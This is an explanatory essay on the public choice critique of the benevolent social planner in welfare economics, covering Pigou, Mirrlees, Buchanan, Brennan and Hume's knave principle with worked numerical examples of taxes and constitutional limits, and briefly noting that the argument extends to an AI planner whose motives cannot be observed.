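# The public choice critique of the benevolent social planner

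## The social planner in welfare economics

In welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies and institutions by their effect on people's well-being, a social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses policies or allocations to maximise social welfare. Only scarce resources and, in some models, scarce information constrain the planner. Economists use the planner to work out what the best policy would be, then compare actual markets and taxes with it. From the 1950s onwards, the founders of public choice, the study of politics with the tools of economics, objected that no government resembles this planner. Governments consist of people with their own aims who know only part of what the planner knows, so the planner's answer may be a poor guide to what a government with the power to act will do. The dispute bears on any proposal to entrust policy to a single well-meaning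 authority, including an AI system trained to serve human welfare.

### The planner's problem

The planner needs a social welfare function, which is a rule that ranks social outcomes, usually by combining the well-being of individuals with chosen weights. In the simplest version each person i consumes an amount xᵢ and gets from it a utility uᵢ(xᵢ), a number that stands for that person's well-being. Given a weight aᵢ for each person and a total R of resources, the planner's problem is to

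maximise a₁u₁(x₁) + a₂u₂(x₂) + … + aₙuₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ R.

If people value an extra unit of consumption less the more they already have, the planner distributes resources until the benefit of a small increase in consumption, multiplied by the recipient's weight, is the same for everyone. Otherwise, the planner could raise the weighted total by moving a little consumption from one person to another.

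Suppose a planner divides 15 units between two people to maximize the weighted sum of their utilities, and each person's utility is the square root of consumption. With equal weights, each person gets 7.5 units. If the first person's weight is 2 and the second's is 1, the planner equates their weighted marginal utilities, so 2/(2√x₁) = 1/(2√x₂). This gives √x₁ = 2√x₂ and therefore x₁ = 4x₂, so the first person gets 12 units and the second gets 3. Each split is optimal for its weights. Moving from the equal split to 12 and 3 lowers the unweighted sum of utilities from about 5.48 to 5.20 but raises the weighted sum from about 8.22 to 8.66. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either sum, so someone must choose the weights before the calculation can begin.

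Both splits are also Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Every other split that uses up all 15 units is Pareto efficient too, and each solves the planner's problem for some pair of weights. For example, a split of 10 and 5 is the solution when the weights are about 1.41 and 1.

### What markets can do without a planner

A planner who had to set every person's consumption of every good would need to know everyone's tastes and every firm's technology. Two theorems describe when markets can allocate goods without such a planner, and Blaug's *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated* summarizes both. The first is that every equilibrium of perfectly competitive markets (those in which no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices) is Pareto efficient, with certain exceptions. The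 second is that competitive markets can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation if the state first redistributes the property and other claims on income that people start with.

Economists usually interpret these theorems in terms of the planner. Varying the planner's weights produces the whole range of efficient allocations, and by the first theorem a competitive market reaches one of them. Buyers and sellers who look only after themselves therefore arrive at an allocation that some planner would have chosen. That planner's weights depend on who owned what at the start. If the two people in the example begin with 10 and 5 units and have nothing else to trade, they keep what they have, which is also what a planner with weights of 1.41 and 1 would choose. A planner with equal weights would want an equal split, and by the second theorem need only transfer 2.5 units and leave the rest to trade.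 The transfer must be a lump sum, an amount that does not depend on anything the person does, because otherwise it will change how much people work and save.

The exceptions to the first theorem are the cases of market failure. Blaug lists externalities, public goods, economies of scale and imperfect information. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. A public good, such as national defence, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so private sellers supply too little of it.

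In the early twentieth century, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou worked out the theory of what are now called externalities. His book *The Economics of Welfare* compares what an investor gains from the last pound put into a business with what society gains from it. Self-interest leads investors to even out private gains across industries, but when private and social gains diverge, the social gains remain uneven and national income falls short of its maximum. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damages buildings and vegetables and raises the neighbours' bills for laundry and artificial light. A lighthouse is the opposite case, because many ships benefit from it without paying a toll. Pigou argued that the parties to a contract cannot close the gap by changing its terms, because the people affected are outsiders to it, but that the state can, most obviously with "bounties and taxes".

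Suppose a factory earns a profit of £10 on its first tonne of output, £8 on the second, then £6, £4 and £2, and the smoke from each tonne costs the neighbours £5. The owner, who does not pay for the damage, makes all five tonnes. Profits come to £30 and damage to £25, a net gain of £5. Stopping at three tonnes would bring profits of £24 and damage of £15, a net gain of £9. A tax of £5 a tonne leads the owner to stop there, because the fourth tonne would now lose £1. The right rate for a corrective tax is the harm that one more unit does at the efficient level of output. Whoever sets the tax has to know that this harm is £5, and has to want the efficient outcome more than the revenue or the factory owner's goodwill.

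Pigou saw this difficulty. In a later chapter of *The Economics of Welfare* he wrote that a market failure creates only a prima facie case for intervention, because economists should not simply compare actual markets with the best adjustment they can imagine in their studies. Public authorities are "liable alike to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption", and a loud part of the electorate, if it organises, may easily outweigh the whole. Still, he thought British government had grown more honest and more capable over the previous century, and he put his trust in specialist commissions whose members would serve long terms, mostly free of electoral pressure. A commentary published by AIER, an American free-market institute, describes him as perhaps too optimistic about reforming the state but under no illusions about its failings. So it is not quite fair to trace the all-wise,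 all-good planner to Pigou himself, though it is fairer to trace it to his tax as economists came to teach it, without the chapter of warnings.

### From welfare functions to optimal taxation

Pigou mostly used the size of national income as his measure. By the 1930s many economists doubted that they had any scientific basis for choosing weights, since that meant comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski 2025) describes how they tried to avoid such comparisons. One group relied only on Pareto efficiency, but found that it settled very little because most policies hurt somebody. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if no compensation takes place. Cost-benefit analysts still apply this test by adding up what each person would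 pay for a policy. But rich people can pay more than poor people, so their wishes count for more in the total, and the distribution of income in effect sets the weights.

Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 instead made the value judgements explicit in a social welfare function. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2021), in *Individualism and Ethics*, argue that Samuelson consistently held that judgements about welfare must rest on ethical assumptions. Samuelson thought economists could properly trace the consequences of values they did not share, but that society should supply the values. Society has not supplied them in any usable form, and Manski observes that economists therefore have to make up the welfare function themselves. He suspects that some choose one that justifies the policy they already favour. The choice can be easy to miss. In climate models such as William Nordhaus's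 DICE, a planner balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage that warming does to world output, so a dollar of damage in a given year counts the same in a rich country as in a poor one.

The most developed use of the planner is the theory of optimal taxation. In *Optimal Taxation in Theory and Practice*, Mankiw, Weinzierl and Yagan (2009) describe its standard form, in which a planner chooses a tax system to maximise a social welfare function under constraints. The planner is typically a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's utility. In 1927 Frank Ramsey asked how to raise a fixed revenue from taxes on goods alone, and found that the heaviest taxes should fall on the goods whose sales respond least to price. A planner free to use any tax would do better with lump-sum taxes, and if ability were observable, could tax abler people more without discouraging anyone from working. But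 governments can observe only income, which depends on both ability and effort.

Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, built this limit into the problem. Each person has a skill level n and works for a time y, which yields an amount of labour ny. The government sets a schedule c, where c(ny) is the most that someone who supplies that much labour may consume after tax. Each person then chooses the working time they prefer under the schedule. The government seeks the schedule that maximises total welfare, given these choices and the fact that people cannot consume more than the economy produces.

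A two-person example shows how hidden information limits redistribution. A surgeon can earn £150,000 and a clerk £50,000, and the planner wants each to have £100,000 to spend. If the planner knew who was who, a fixed charge of £50,000 on the surgeon would achieve this, and working less would not reduce the charge. The surgeon would end up worse off than the clerk, with the same income and more work. Mankiw and colleagues note that this is typical of the full-information solution. But a planner who sees only incomes cannot tell a clerk from a surgeon who works a third of the hours and earns £50,000. If the surgeon will not work the extra hours for less than £40,000 more in take-home pay, the most equal division that keeps the surgeon working full hours is £120,000 for the surgeon and £80,000 for the clerk. Blundell and Preston (2019) make the general point in *Principles of tax design, public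 policy and beyond* that the combination of work and pay the government intends for a person must be more attractive than what that person could get by posing as someone less able.

Mirrlees expected his analysis to support high tax rates, but his first calculations gave lower and flatter ones. Later results have varied a good deal, and Mankiw and colleagues attribute much of the variation to one input, the shape of the upper tail of the ability distribution. Matti Tuomala assumed a thin tail and found that marginal rates should fall over most of the income range. Emmanuel Saez assumed a thicker tail and found rates of 50 to 80 per cent on high incomes. When Mankiw and colleagues fitted both shapes to American data on high wages, they could barely tell the two curves apart.

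### The assumptions behind the model

Mirrlees's planner has one limitation, which is that it cannot observe people's earning ability. In other respects it is still an unusual ruler, like Pigou's ideal tax-setter, and economists who read the model's solution as a forecast of what a government would do take at least five things for granted.

The planner has good motives. In the example of the 15 units, the two people's shares add up to 15 and the planner keeps nothing. The sum the planner maximises includes no term for the planner's own income, career or re-election. Blundell and Preston quote Mirrlees's view that "Governments should do good". That view is sound, but it gives no reason to expect that governments will do good.

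Welfare economists also assume that the planner has enough information to do its job. Even in Mirrlees's model, the government knows people's preferences and how skills are distributed across the population, and it runs the tax system at no cost. Mirrlees listed the state's near-perfect information among his simplifications and admitted that the assumption was false for some kinds of self-employed work.

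The social planner pursues an agreed objective. Its weights are set before the problem starts, and everyone accepts them as society's own, although Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem casts doubt on whether any fair procedure could derive a social ranking from individual rankings.

The planner is assumed to keep promises. Mirrlees's economy is timeless, so the question does not arise there, and Mankiw and colleagues remark that later work in his tradition has generally avoided cases in which the planner cannot commit to a future policy. Commitment matters because the surgeon, by earning £150,000, reveals the skill that the planner could not see. The planner could then impose the fixed charge the next year, and a surgeon who expected this would hide that skill from the start by earning no more than a clerk.

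Finally, in the model, nobody but the planner can influence policy. The factory owner in Pigou's case responds to the tax by making less smoke. A real owner might instead spend money to get the rate cut or to choose the person who sets it.

### The origin of public choice

A small group of writers, most of them American, began to question these assumptions systematically in the 1950s and 1960s. Pigou had treated ignorance and pressure as reasons for caution, to be considered after the economic analysis. The public choice school included them in the analysis by assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own aims much as consumers and firms do. Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), modelled parties that choose policies in order to win elections. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), rejected the idea that the state is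 a single being with its own purpose. They asked which voting rules individuals would accept, given that a majority can make everyone else worse off and that unanimous agreement takes a lot of time and bargaining. Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986, became the school's best-known critic of advice addressed to a benevolent despot. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why a small group with a lot at stake, such as the producers of one crop, organises more readily than the millions of consumers who each lose a few pence to it. This gave a general reason for what Pigou had noticed about the loud part of an electorate.

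## A standard for judging policy, or a description of government?

If economists calculate that the best tax on a factory's smoke is £5 a tonne, they can use that figure as a yardstick for actual policy. If the actual tax is £3, the factory in the earlier example makes four tonnes instead of three, and the net gain is £8 instead of £9. The wrong rate costs society £1, no matter who set it or why. Economists can also use the £5 as a forecast, by assuming that a government with the power to tax smoke will charge that amount. The accuracy of the forecast then depends on how closely the government resembles the planner. Public choice theorists have mostly attacked the forecast, though some also doubt the yardstick.

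### From market failure to government action

The usual case for intervention is that the market outcome falls short of the efficient one, a planner with the power to tax and spend could correct it, and therefore the government should act. Someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, which follows only if the government would use its power much as the imaginary planner would. The government need not match the planner exactly, since closing half the gap would still be an improvement if it did no greater harm elsewhere. But the argument needs some claim about how the actual government will behave, and calculating the best policy does not supply one.

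Economists have often left that claim out. Richard Musgrave wrote in his 1959 textbook on public finance that, because people will not pay voluntarily for public goods, "government must step in and compulsion is called for". *Public Goods and the Theory of Government*, an article in the Cato Journal, describes this as perhaps the most prevalent policy conclusion in all of economic theory. Holcombe, in *Make Economics Policy-Relevant*, points to the title of Paul Samuelson's 1954 article on public goods, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". Samuelson showed why markets undersupply such goods but did not discuss how a government would come to supply the right amount, so his account is a theory of public expenditure only if governments do what the planner would do. A year later he called it "a theory" rather than "the" theory.

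In *Market Failure and Political Failure*, Buchanan (1988) wrote that mid-century welfare economists never asked whether government would correct market failures, because they implicitly assumed that it worked ideally. He wanted a matching study of political failure, meaning government action that falls short of the efficient outcome. He observed that almost every real market fails when compared with the ideal, but that this has no policy implications until someone shows that another feasible arrangement would do better. Harold Demsetz had already coined the term "nirvana fallacy" for the habit of judging real arrangements against ideal ones.

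### Wicksell, Buchanan and the benevolent despot

The complaint is older than public choice. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wrote that even the latest manuals of public finance left him with the impression of "some sort of philosophy of enlightened and benevolent despotism" and reminded him of the old rule "everything for the people, nothing by the people". Brooks quotes the passage in Buchanan's translation in *Buchanan's Accounts of the Serendipitous Discovery of Wicksell*.

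Wicksell wanted parliaments to vote on each spending plan together with the taxes to pay for it, and to pass it only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agreed. He reasoned that if a plan is worth more than it costs, there must be some way of sharing the cost that leaves all parties better off, and that if nobody can find one, the plan is not worth its cost (Thomas 2023, *Knut Wicksell*). He worried about ministers' private motives and the hold of the wealthy on parliament, but he was not trying to shrink the state. He expected governments to take on more under this voting rule, because people would stop opposing useful projects once nobody could make them pay more than they had agreed to.

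Buchanan often said he found Wicksell's book by chance in a Chicago library in the summer of 1948. Brooks reports that the historian Marianne Johnson found quotations from it in the dissertation he had already submitted, but the book clearly mattered to him. The following year, in *The Pure Theory of Government Finance* (1949), he complained that maximising "social utility" gives fiscal authorities little or no direct guidance (quoted in Essential Scholars, *The "Organismic" versus the Individualistic Conception of Collective Choice*, 2023). He also wrote that the state "has no ends other than those of its individual members" (quoted in Essential Scholars, *The Individualistic Approach to Fiscal Policy*, 2023). He was attacking the idea that society has a purpose of its own for a planner to maximise, but Brooks notes that he had not yet taken up Wicksell's point about benevolent despots.

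In a 1967 book that the blog Cafe Hayek quotes, Buchanan wrote that "the omniscient and benevolent despot does not exist" and that assuming otherwise for convenience only confuses the analysis. In a 1968 essay, the first in his *Politics as Public Choice* (2000), he accused most economists of treating government as a potentially benevolent despot and themselves as its advisers. He thought this position was comfortable because once an economist has defined the public interest, every economic problem has a solution, and someone else has to carry it out.

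In his Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (1986), Buchanan summarised Wicksell's message as advice to economists to stop "proffering policy advice as if they were employed by a benevolent despot" and to study instead the institutions through which governments make decisions. Sugden explains in *What should economists do now?* that the imagined client has to be both benevolent and a despot because advice on how to maximise social welfare is addressed to someone who wants to maximise it and has the power to do whatever that takes.

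Holcombe goes further and argues that economists should drop the omniscient benevolent dictator from policy analysis, because governments lack the necessary information, officials respond to their own incentives, and no one person decides policy. Even dictators must reward the soldiers and police who keep them in power. He quotes Milton Friedman's 1947 review of a book in which Abba Lerner set out the conditions for an ideal use of resources. Friedman wrote that much of what looked like a programme was simply "an admonition to the state that it behave correctly and intelligently". Holcombe suspects that economists still use the dictator model partly because the mathematics is elegant. He also thinks that governments would rather hire an economist who offers the optimal solution than one who warns that any policy will probably make matters worse.

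### Three groups vote on a pollution tax

Buchanan's 1988 article includes a small model of what happens when voters set a corrective tax. A competitive industry pollutes, and everyone belongs to exactly one of three equal groups: people who buy the product, people who suffer from the pollution, and people the industry does not affect. Everyone knows what the tax would do and votes for whatever leaves them best off. Buchanan used only rankings, but the logic is easier to follow with numbers.

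Suppose the product costs 20 a unit to make, each unit does 20 of damage, and buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q. With a tax of t per unit, the price is 20 + t, so buyers take 80 − t units. Competition keeps producers' profits at zero. The buyers' surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, is (80 − t)²/2. The damage is 20(80 − t), and the tax raises t(80 − t), which the government shares equally among the three groups. The table gives each group's net position, rounded, at four tax rates.

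| Tax per unit | Output | Buyers | Sufferers | Unaffected | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 3,200 | −1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 60 | 2,200 | −800 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,333 | −267 | 533 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who wants the largest total picks a tax of 20, equal to the damage each unit does. Buyers rank no tax first, then 20, then 40, and last the tax of 80 that shuts the industry down. Sufferers rank the four in the opposite order. The unaffected care only about their share of the revenue, which is largest at 40, so they rank 40 first and 20 second. They are indifferent between no tax and a tax of 80 because both raise nothing.

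A tax of 40 therefore beats each of the others. Sufferers and the unaffected vote for it against 0 or 20, and buyers and the unaffected vote for it against 80. Total surplus is then 1,600, the same as with no tax, because output is now 20 units too low instead of 20 units too high. A tax of 40 would still win if other rates were allowed, because sufferers would want 70 and buyers would still want none.

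The efficient tax would add 200 to the total, so a bargain of the kind Wicksell had in mind is possible. If parliament imposes a tax of 20 and gives buyers all 1,200 of the revenue, buyers are still 200 worse off than with no tax, and sufferers are 400 better off. If sufferers then pay buyers 300, each group gains 100. Buchanan doubted that such a bargain would survive in politics, because the unaffected would notice a new source of revenue and insist on a share. If they get a third of the revenue, buyers are 600 worse off than with no tax, and sufferers will not pay 600 for a benefit worth 400. The refund is also awkward to design, because buyers who expected to get back the tax on each purchase would go on buying as before.

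This result depends partly on dividing people so neatly. If everyone bought the product, suffered from it and shared the revenue equally, everyone would vote for a tax of 20, as Buchanan says. But partial overlap may not be enough. Suppose the same two-thirds of the population both buy and suffer, and the other third still gets a third of the revenue. The efficient tax would then bring the majority a gain of 200 but cost it 400 in revenue that goes to the others, so the majority would vote for no tax. If it could keep all the revenue, it would vote for 20, even though the division of revenue doesn't affect the planner's total.

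Buchanan's model also does not imply that government action always fails. He pointed out that when the efficient tax is higher than the one that raises the most revenue, the majority moves output in the right direction. If each unit did 50 of damage, total surplus would be −800 with no tax and 450 with the efficient tax of 50. The majority would still choose a tax of 40, which gives a surplus of 400. With these demand and cost figures, the majority's tax is better than no tax if the damage exceeds 20 a unit and worse if it is less.

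### Whether a yardstick has to describe anyone

Economists who use the planner can fairly reply that when they calculate an efficient tax of 20, they are not predicting that any parliament will choose it. Many of them know that it may not. Pigou warned about sectional pressure and corruption, and Samuelson wrote in his 1954 article that the best solution exists but the problem is how to find it.

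Buchanan himself needs this standard, because he compares the majority's tax with the efficient one to show that the vote fails. Without the 1,800, he would have no political failure to report. He accepted that economists can compare the failures of markets and politics only if they measure both on the same scale. He also criticised colleagues who assumed that markets work and politics fails, as well as welfare economists who assumed the opposite.

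The standard may not require a planner. Sugden points out that "better for society" can mean better as agreed by all its members, instead of better as judged by someone in charge. The bargain in which sufferers pay buyers 300 meets this standard, since two groups gain and the third loses nothing. A tax of 20 with the revenue shared equally does not, because it costs buyers 1,000, even though total surplus is just as high. Agreement is a more demanding standard than total surplus, and it would rule out many policies that a planner would adopt.

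Some critics also reject efficiency as a standard. Buchanan doubted that anyone could define the efficient outcome without knowing people's preferences independently of their market choices, though in 1988 he set this doubt aside for the sake of argument. Holcombe objects that closing the gap between actual and efficient markets has contributed little to living standards over the past century compared with new products such as jet aircraft and email. He may well be right, but the damage from factory smoke remains just as large, so his point is a reason to measure progress as well as efficiency.

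### Advice that depends on who carries it out

The defence works for economists who only measure outcomes. But most economists also give advice, and the same advice can be good or bad depending on who will act on it.

A planner free to cut taxes or raise spending at any time would stimulate the economy in a slump. Holcombe cites William Nordhaus's 1975 model of the political business cycle, in which governments stimulate the economy before elections because voters reward growth and low unemployment. An economist who recommends leaving the timing to the government has to consider whether it will respond to the economy or to upcoming elections, which can't be inferred from when a planner would act.

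The pollution tax raises the same difficulty. The efficient tax is above zero whether each unit does 10 of damage or 50, so an economist who looks only at the planner's solution will advise parliament to tax the industry in both cases. If the majority will choose 40 either way, that advice is good when the damage is 50 and harmful when it is 10. With damage of 20, it would be better to let parliament tax the industry but cap the rate at 20, a limit that a planner would not need. Sufferers and the unaffected would then vote for the highest rate allowed, and total surplus would reach 1,800.

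Buchanan put his hopes in general rules like this. People choosing a rule for many future taxes, unlike people voting on a single tax, do not know which group they will belong to. Someone equally likely to end up in any of the three groups would expect a third of the total, and so would prefer a total of 1,800 to one of 1,600. In this example, though, whoever writes the rule still has to know how much damage the industry does.

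Ramsey's rule, which puts the heaviest taxes on the goods whose sales respond least to price, is a harder case, because the right advice for a benevolent planner may be the wrong advice for an actual government. Nobody can observe these responses directly, so a government has to estimate them, and every industry would gain from an estimate that overstated how much its own sales respond to price. Holcombe argues that, on reasonable assumptions about the politics of making such estimates, any attempt to follow the rule would be less efficient than taxing all goods at one rate. This is a strong claim and depends on those assumptions, but if he is right, an economist who knows the rule is correct for a planner should advise an actual government against trying it. Even this argument judges policy against the planner's solution, because Holcombe ranks the two tax systems by how much efficiency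 each one loses.

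## Assuming the same motives in office and in the market

The usual case for taxing factory smoke assumes an owner who cares only about profit and an official who cares only about the public. An economist could just as easily assume the reverse. An owner who cared about the neighbours' laundry would limit the smoke without a tax, and an official who cared only about the owner's goodwill would never impose one. In both cases, the economist's assumptions about motives determine whether the market or the government does better, without any study of how either behaves.

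Behavioural symmetry is the rule that anyone comparing institutions must assume that people have the same motives in each. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defend it in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, chapter 4 of *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argue that an economist who changes the rules and the motives together cannot tell which caused the difference in results, which is also why experimenters change one thing at a time. People may still behave differently in office, but the economist has to explain the difference by what the rules reward and punish. DBx, who writes for the blog Cafe Hayek, gives the example of a senator who is careful with family money but votes every year for deficits. The senator's household pays its own debts, while other people will pay the government's, so the same motives can explain both habits.

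Symmetry does not imply that everyone is selfish. An economist could satisfy it by assuming that all owners and officials are altruistic, or that one in ten of each group is dishonest. Brennan and Buchanan accept this and offer separate arguments for modelling people as *homo economicus*, the self-interested maximiser of economics textbooks.

Symmetry does not imply that officials are worse than other people. In *The Threat of Leviathan*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan urged readers to stop searching for evil men and to look at "institutions manned by ordinary people". He and Brennan later argued, however, that if a government auctioned a monopoly, the top bidder would probably be whoever meant to exploit it most, and they expected political office to attract people in much the same way. This argument is compatible with symmetry because any difference between officials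 and other people would come from how offices are filled, but it adds a claim about how that selection works. A country that chose its officials by examination or by lot might get different people.

Brennan and Buchanan also set aside the possibility that holding office changes what people want. They knew that other scholars had written about such a change, and replied that anyone who believes in it has to show that it happens. Assuming the same motives in office and in the market is a sensible way to start comparing the two, though field studies of officials' motives could show that the assumption is wrong.

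### The knave principle

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed a much stronger rule, now known as the knave principle. Anyone designing a constitution, he wrote, should suppose every man "a knave" with no aim but private interest. Hume admitted it was strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact", and gave two reasons for it. The first is that honour restrains people in private life, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves the party, so they soon learn to ignore everyone else. The second is that an assembly decides by majority, so if 51 of its 100 members vote for their private interest, it acts as if it had no honest members, even if the other 49 vote for the public good.

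The second reason works only if the 51 want the same thing. If their private interests conflict, the honest 49 may decide the outcome, as in Hume's main example. He thought the House of Commons of his day could have taken all power from the king and the lords, but held back because many members wanted offices that the crown could give them. In his account, these members and "the honest and disinterested part of the house" together protected the constitution, so it did not depend on self-interested members alone.

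In America, Alexander Hamilton took the maxim directly from Hume. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that because men are not angels, a constitution should set officeholders' ambitions against one another. But he did not think everyone was a knave. In No. 55 he wrote that republican government depends on virtue more than any other form does, and in No. 57 he wanted constitutions first to find wise and virtuous rulers and then to take precautions to keep them so. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), thought that constitutional government has to assume that people in power will abuse their power for their own ends. He said they do not always do so, but that free institutions exist to guard against the tendency.

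These writers were all giving advice on design, and Buchanan used *homo economicus* in the same spirit. Liberty Fund (2013) calls this his "Humean move". It suited what he called constitutional economics. In *Constitutional Political Economy*, Buchanan explained that this field studies how people choose constraints, whereas ordinary economics studies the choices they make within given constraints.

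### Why Brennan and Buchanan lean towards the worst case

Brennan and Buchanan think people should write constitutions the way a lawyer drafts a building contract. Someone who pays a builder in advance will ask about the builder's reputation first and hire only one they trust. Their lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is for that case. Similarly, people want constitutional rules because rulers may not be kind, so the rules need to work when they aren't.

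Brennan and Buchanan recognized that strict rules also stop good rulers from doing good. A constitutional ban on budget deficits would restrain politicians who borrow to win votes, but it might also prevent a far-sighted government from steadying the economy. To choose between strict and loose rules, a constitutional designer needs some idea of how much harm bad rulers do. Brennan and Buchanan argue that this harm grows more than proportionally with the abuse, so a designer who plans for the average ruler will underestimate it.

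Their example is monopoly, which the industry from the pollution tax can illustrate if its costs and demand stay the same but it no longer pollutes. Under competition, it would sell 80 units at 20. A monopolist out for profit charges 60 and sells 40, and the loss to society from the missing 40 units is ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. If half of all monopolists do this and the other half charge 20 out of public spirit, the average price is 40. If every monopolist charged 40, each would sell 60 units and cause a loss of 200. The true average loss is 400, because half cause a loss of 800 and the rest cause none.

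An economist who models the average monopolist therefore misses half the damage. To get the right figure from a single type of monopolist, the economist would have to assume a price of about 48, which implies worse behaviour than the average. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that the right model lies "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than average behaviour does, and that the textbook profit-maximiser may be near enough. In this example, however, assuming that every monopolist maximises profit by charging 60 gives a loss of 800, twice the true loss.

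Harm also need not grow in this way. An official who takes a bribe twice as large for the same permit may do only twice the harm, or no more harm at all. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, goes further and concludes that every existing defence of *homo economicus* in constitutional design fails, including the arguments from symmetry and from growing harm.

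### A government that maximises revenue

Brennan and Buchanan had already worked out what a tax system designed for a selfish ruler would look like in *The Power to Tax* (1980). In his 1998 foreword, Brennan explains that they kept the despot of traditional public finance but made him egoistic instead of benevolent. This government, which they call Leviathan, collects as much revenue R as the constitution allows. It must spend a fixed share α on public goods and keeps a surplus of S = (1 − α)R. As long as α is below one, more revenue means a larger surplus.

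Brennan and Buchanan did not expect elections to prevent this. Suppose three voters have a total income of 300, and one party promises each of them 100. A rival that announces its platform second can promise 101 to two of the voters and nothing to the third, win by two votes to one, and keep the remaining 98. Brennan and Buchanan add that voters have little reason to study policy closely, that two parties can easily collude, and that permanent officials do not face election.

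The constitution can still limit what the government may tax. Suppose taxable income is Y when there is no tax and shrinks by a fraction ηt when the tax rate is t. Revenue is R = tY(1 − ηt), which reaches its maximum of Y/(4η) at a rate of 1/(2η). If Y is 1,000 and η is 1, the government sets a rate of 50 per cent and collects 250. With α at 0.6, it spends 150 on public goods and keeps 100. If the people writing the constitution want only 90 of public goods, they can let the government tax only 600 of the income. It then collects 150, spends 90 on public goods and keeps 60.

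A planner who needed to raise 150 would instead tax the whole 1,000. A rate of about 18 per cent would be enough, and the loss from discouraged work would be about 17, compared with 75 when a 50 per cent tax falls on the smaller base. The lump-sum tax is ideal for a planner but the most dangerous tax under a revenue-maximising government, which could use it to take everything people can earn beyond subsistence.

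Brennan and Buchanan thought the model had some explanatory power, but wrote that they did not offer it "primarily as a description of political reality". They noted that American government spending had risen from 7 per cent of national product in 1902 to over 30 per cent in 1970, but granted that growth alone does not show that a government is too large. In the book's preface they suggested that even readers who rejected the model might accept its tax rules as insurance against the worst outcomes.

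The constitution insures citizens against Leviathan only if Leviathan obeys it, and the model assumes that it does, although nothing else restrains it. Apolte (2007), in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*, credits them with finding a central weakness in traditional public finance but thinks they leave Barry Weingast's dilemma unsolved: a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it.

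### How much discretion to allow

Suppose d measures the discretion that a constitution gives a ruler. A good ruler uses it to produce benefits worth 10d, and a knave uses it to do harm worth 5d², so doubling a knave's discretion quadruples the harm. If one ruler in ten is a knave, the expected value of the discretion is

0.9 × 10d − 0.1 × 5d² = 9d − 0.5d².

The expected value is highest at d = 9, at 40.5. It falls to zero at d = 18 and is negative beyond that. A designer who thought only about the typical ruler, who is good, would see no need for a limit, but at d = 20 society could expect to lose 20. So Brennan and Buchanan are right that limits can be worth having even where most rulers are decent. This result depends on harm rising faster than discretion. If a knave did harm of 50d instead, the expected value would be 4d, and more discretion would always be better.

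If the designer treats every ruler as a knave, the value of discretion becomes −5d², the best amount is zero, and society gives up the 40.5. In this model the best d equals the ratio of good rulers to knaves, which is 99 if one ruler in a hundred is a knave and 1 if half of them are. The designer therefore needs to estimate the share of knaves, but following the knave principle literally means ignoring that share. The same applies to any ruler whose motives the designer cannot observe, including an AI planner.

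The knave principle works better as advice on designing checks. Suppose that courts could halve a knave's harm to 2.5d² without hindering good rulers. The best level of discretion would double to 18, and its expected value would double to 81. The courts' designers should imagine a knave in office, just as the lawyer imagines a rogue builder, because the courts make a difference only in that case. Brennan and Buchanan's analogy allows this reading. They say that whether a contract is worth drawing up depends on its cost, and that the facts about human motives determine how much the exercise matters.

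If power attracts knaves, the limit should be tighter. If their share rises in proportion to d and reaches one in ten at d = 9, the best limit falls from 9 to about 7.

### Whether rules for knaves drive out good motives

The share of knaves may also depend on the rules themselves. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey made this objection in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). If strict rules make decent officials feel distrusted, some may stop acting decently. Suppose a limit of d = 9 raised the share of knaves to one in five, while a looser limit of 12 left it at one in ten. The tighter limit would have an expected value of −9 and the looser one 36.

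Economists call this effect crowding out. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, describes it as the only effect that systematically works against the ordinary response to prices. His best-known evidence comes from surveys he and Felix Oberholzer-Gee carried out in Swiss communities that the authorities were considering as nuclear waste sites. They asked residents whether they would accept a repository, and then whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident compensation. In one survey of 305 people, 50.8 per cent said yes without payment and 24.6 per cent with it, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). In a second survey of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

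Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. But residents might also have taken the offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Bolle discusses a model of this kind by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people treat a higher payment as evidence that the thing is worth less. When asked about this in the Swiss surveys, few residents said they had taken the offer that way, though people may not know why they changed their minds. The surveys also recorded answers to a hypothetical question, and they tested payments to residents rather than limits on rulers.

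Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld came closer to the constitutional question in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their laboratory experiment, an agent received 120 points and decided how many to give up. A principal gained two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. A selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so if everyone were selfish, control could only help the principal.

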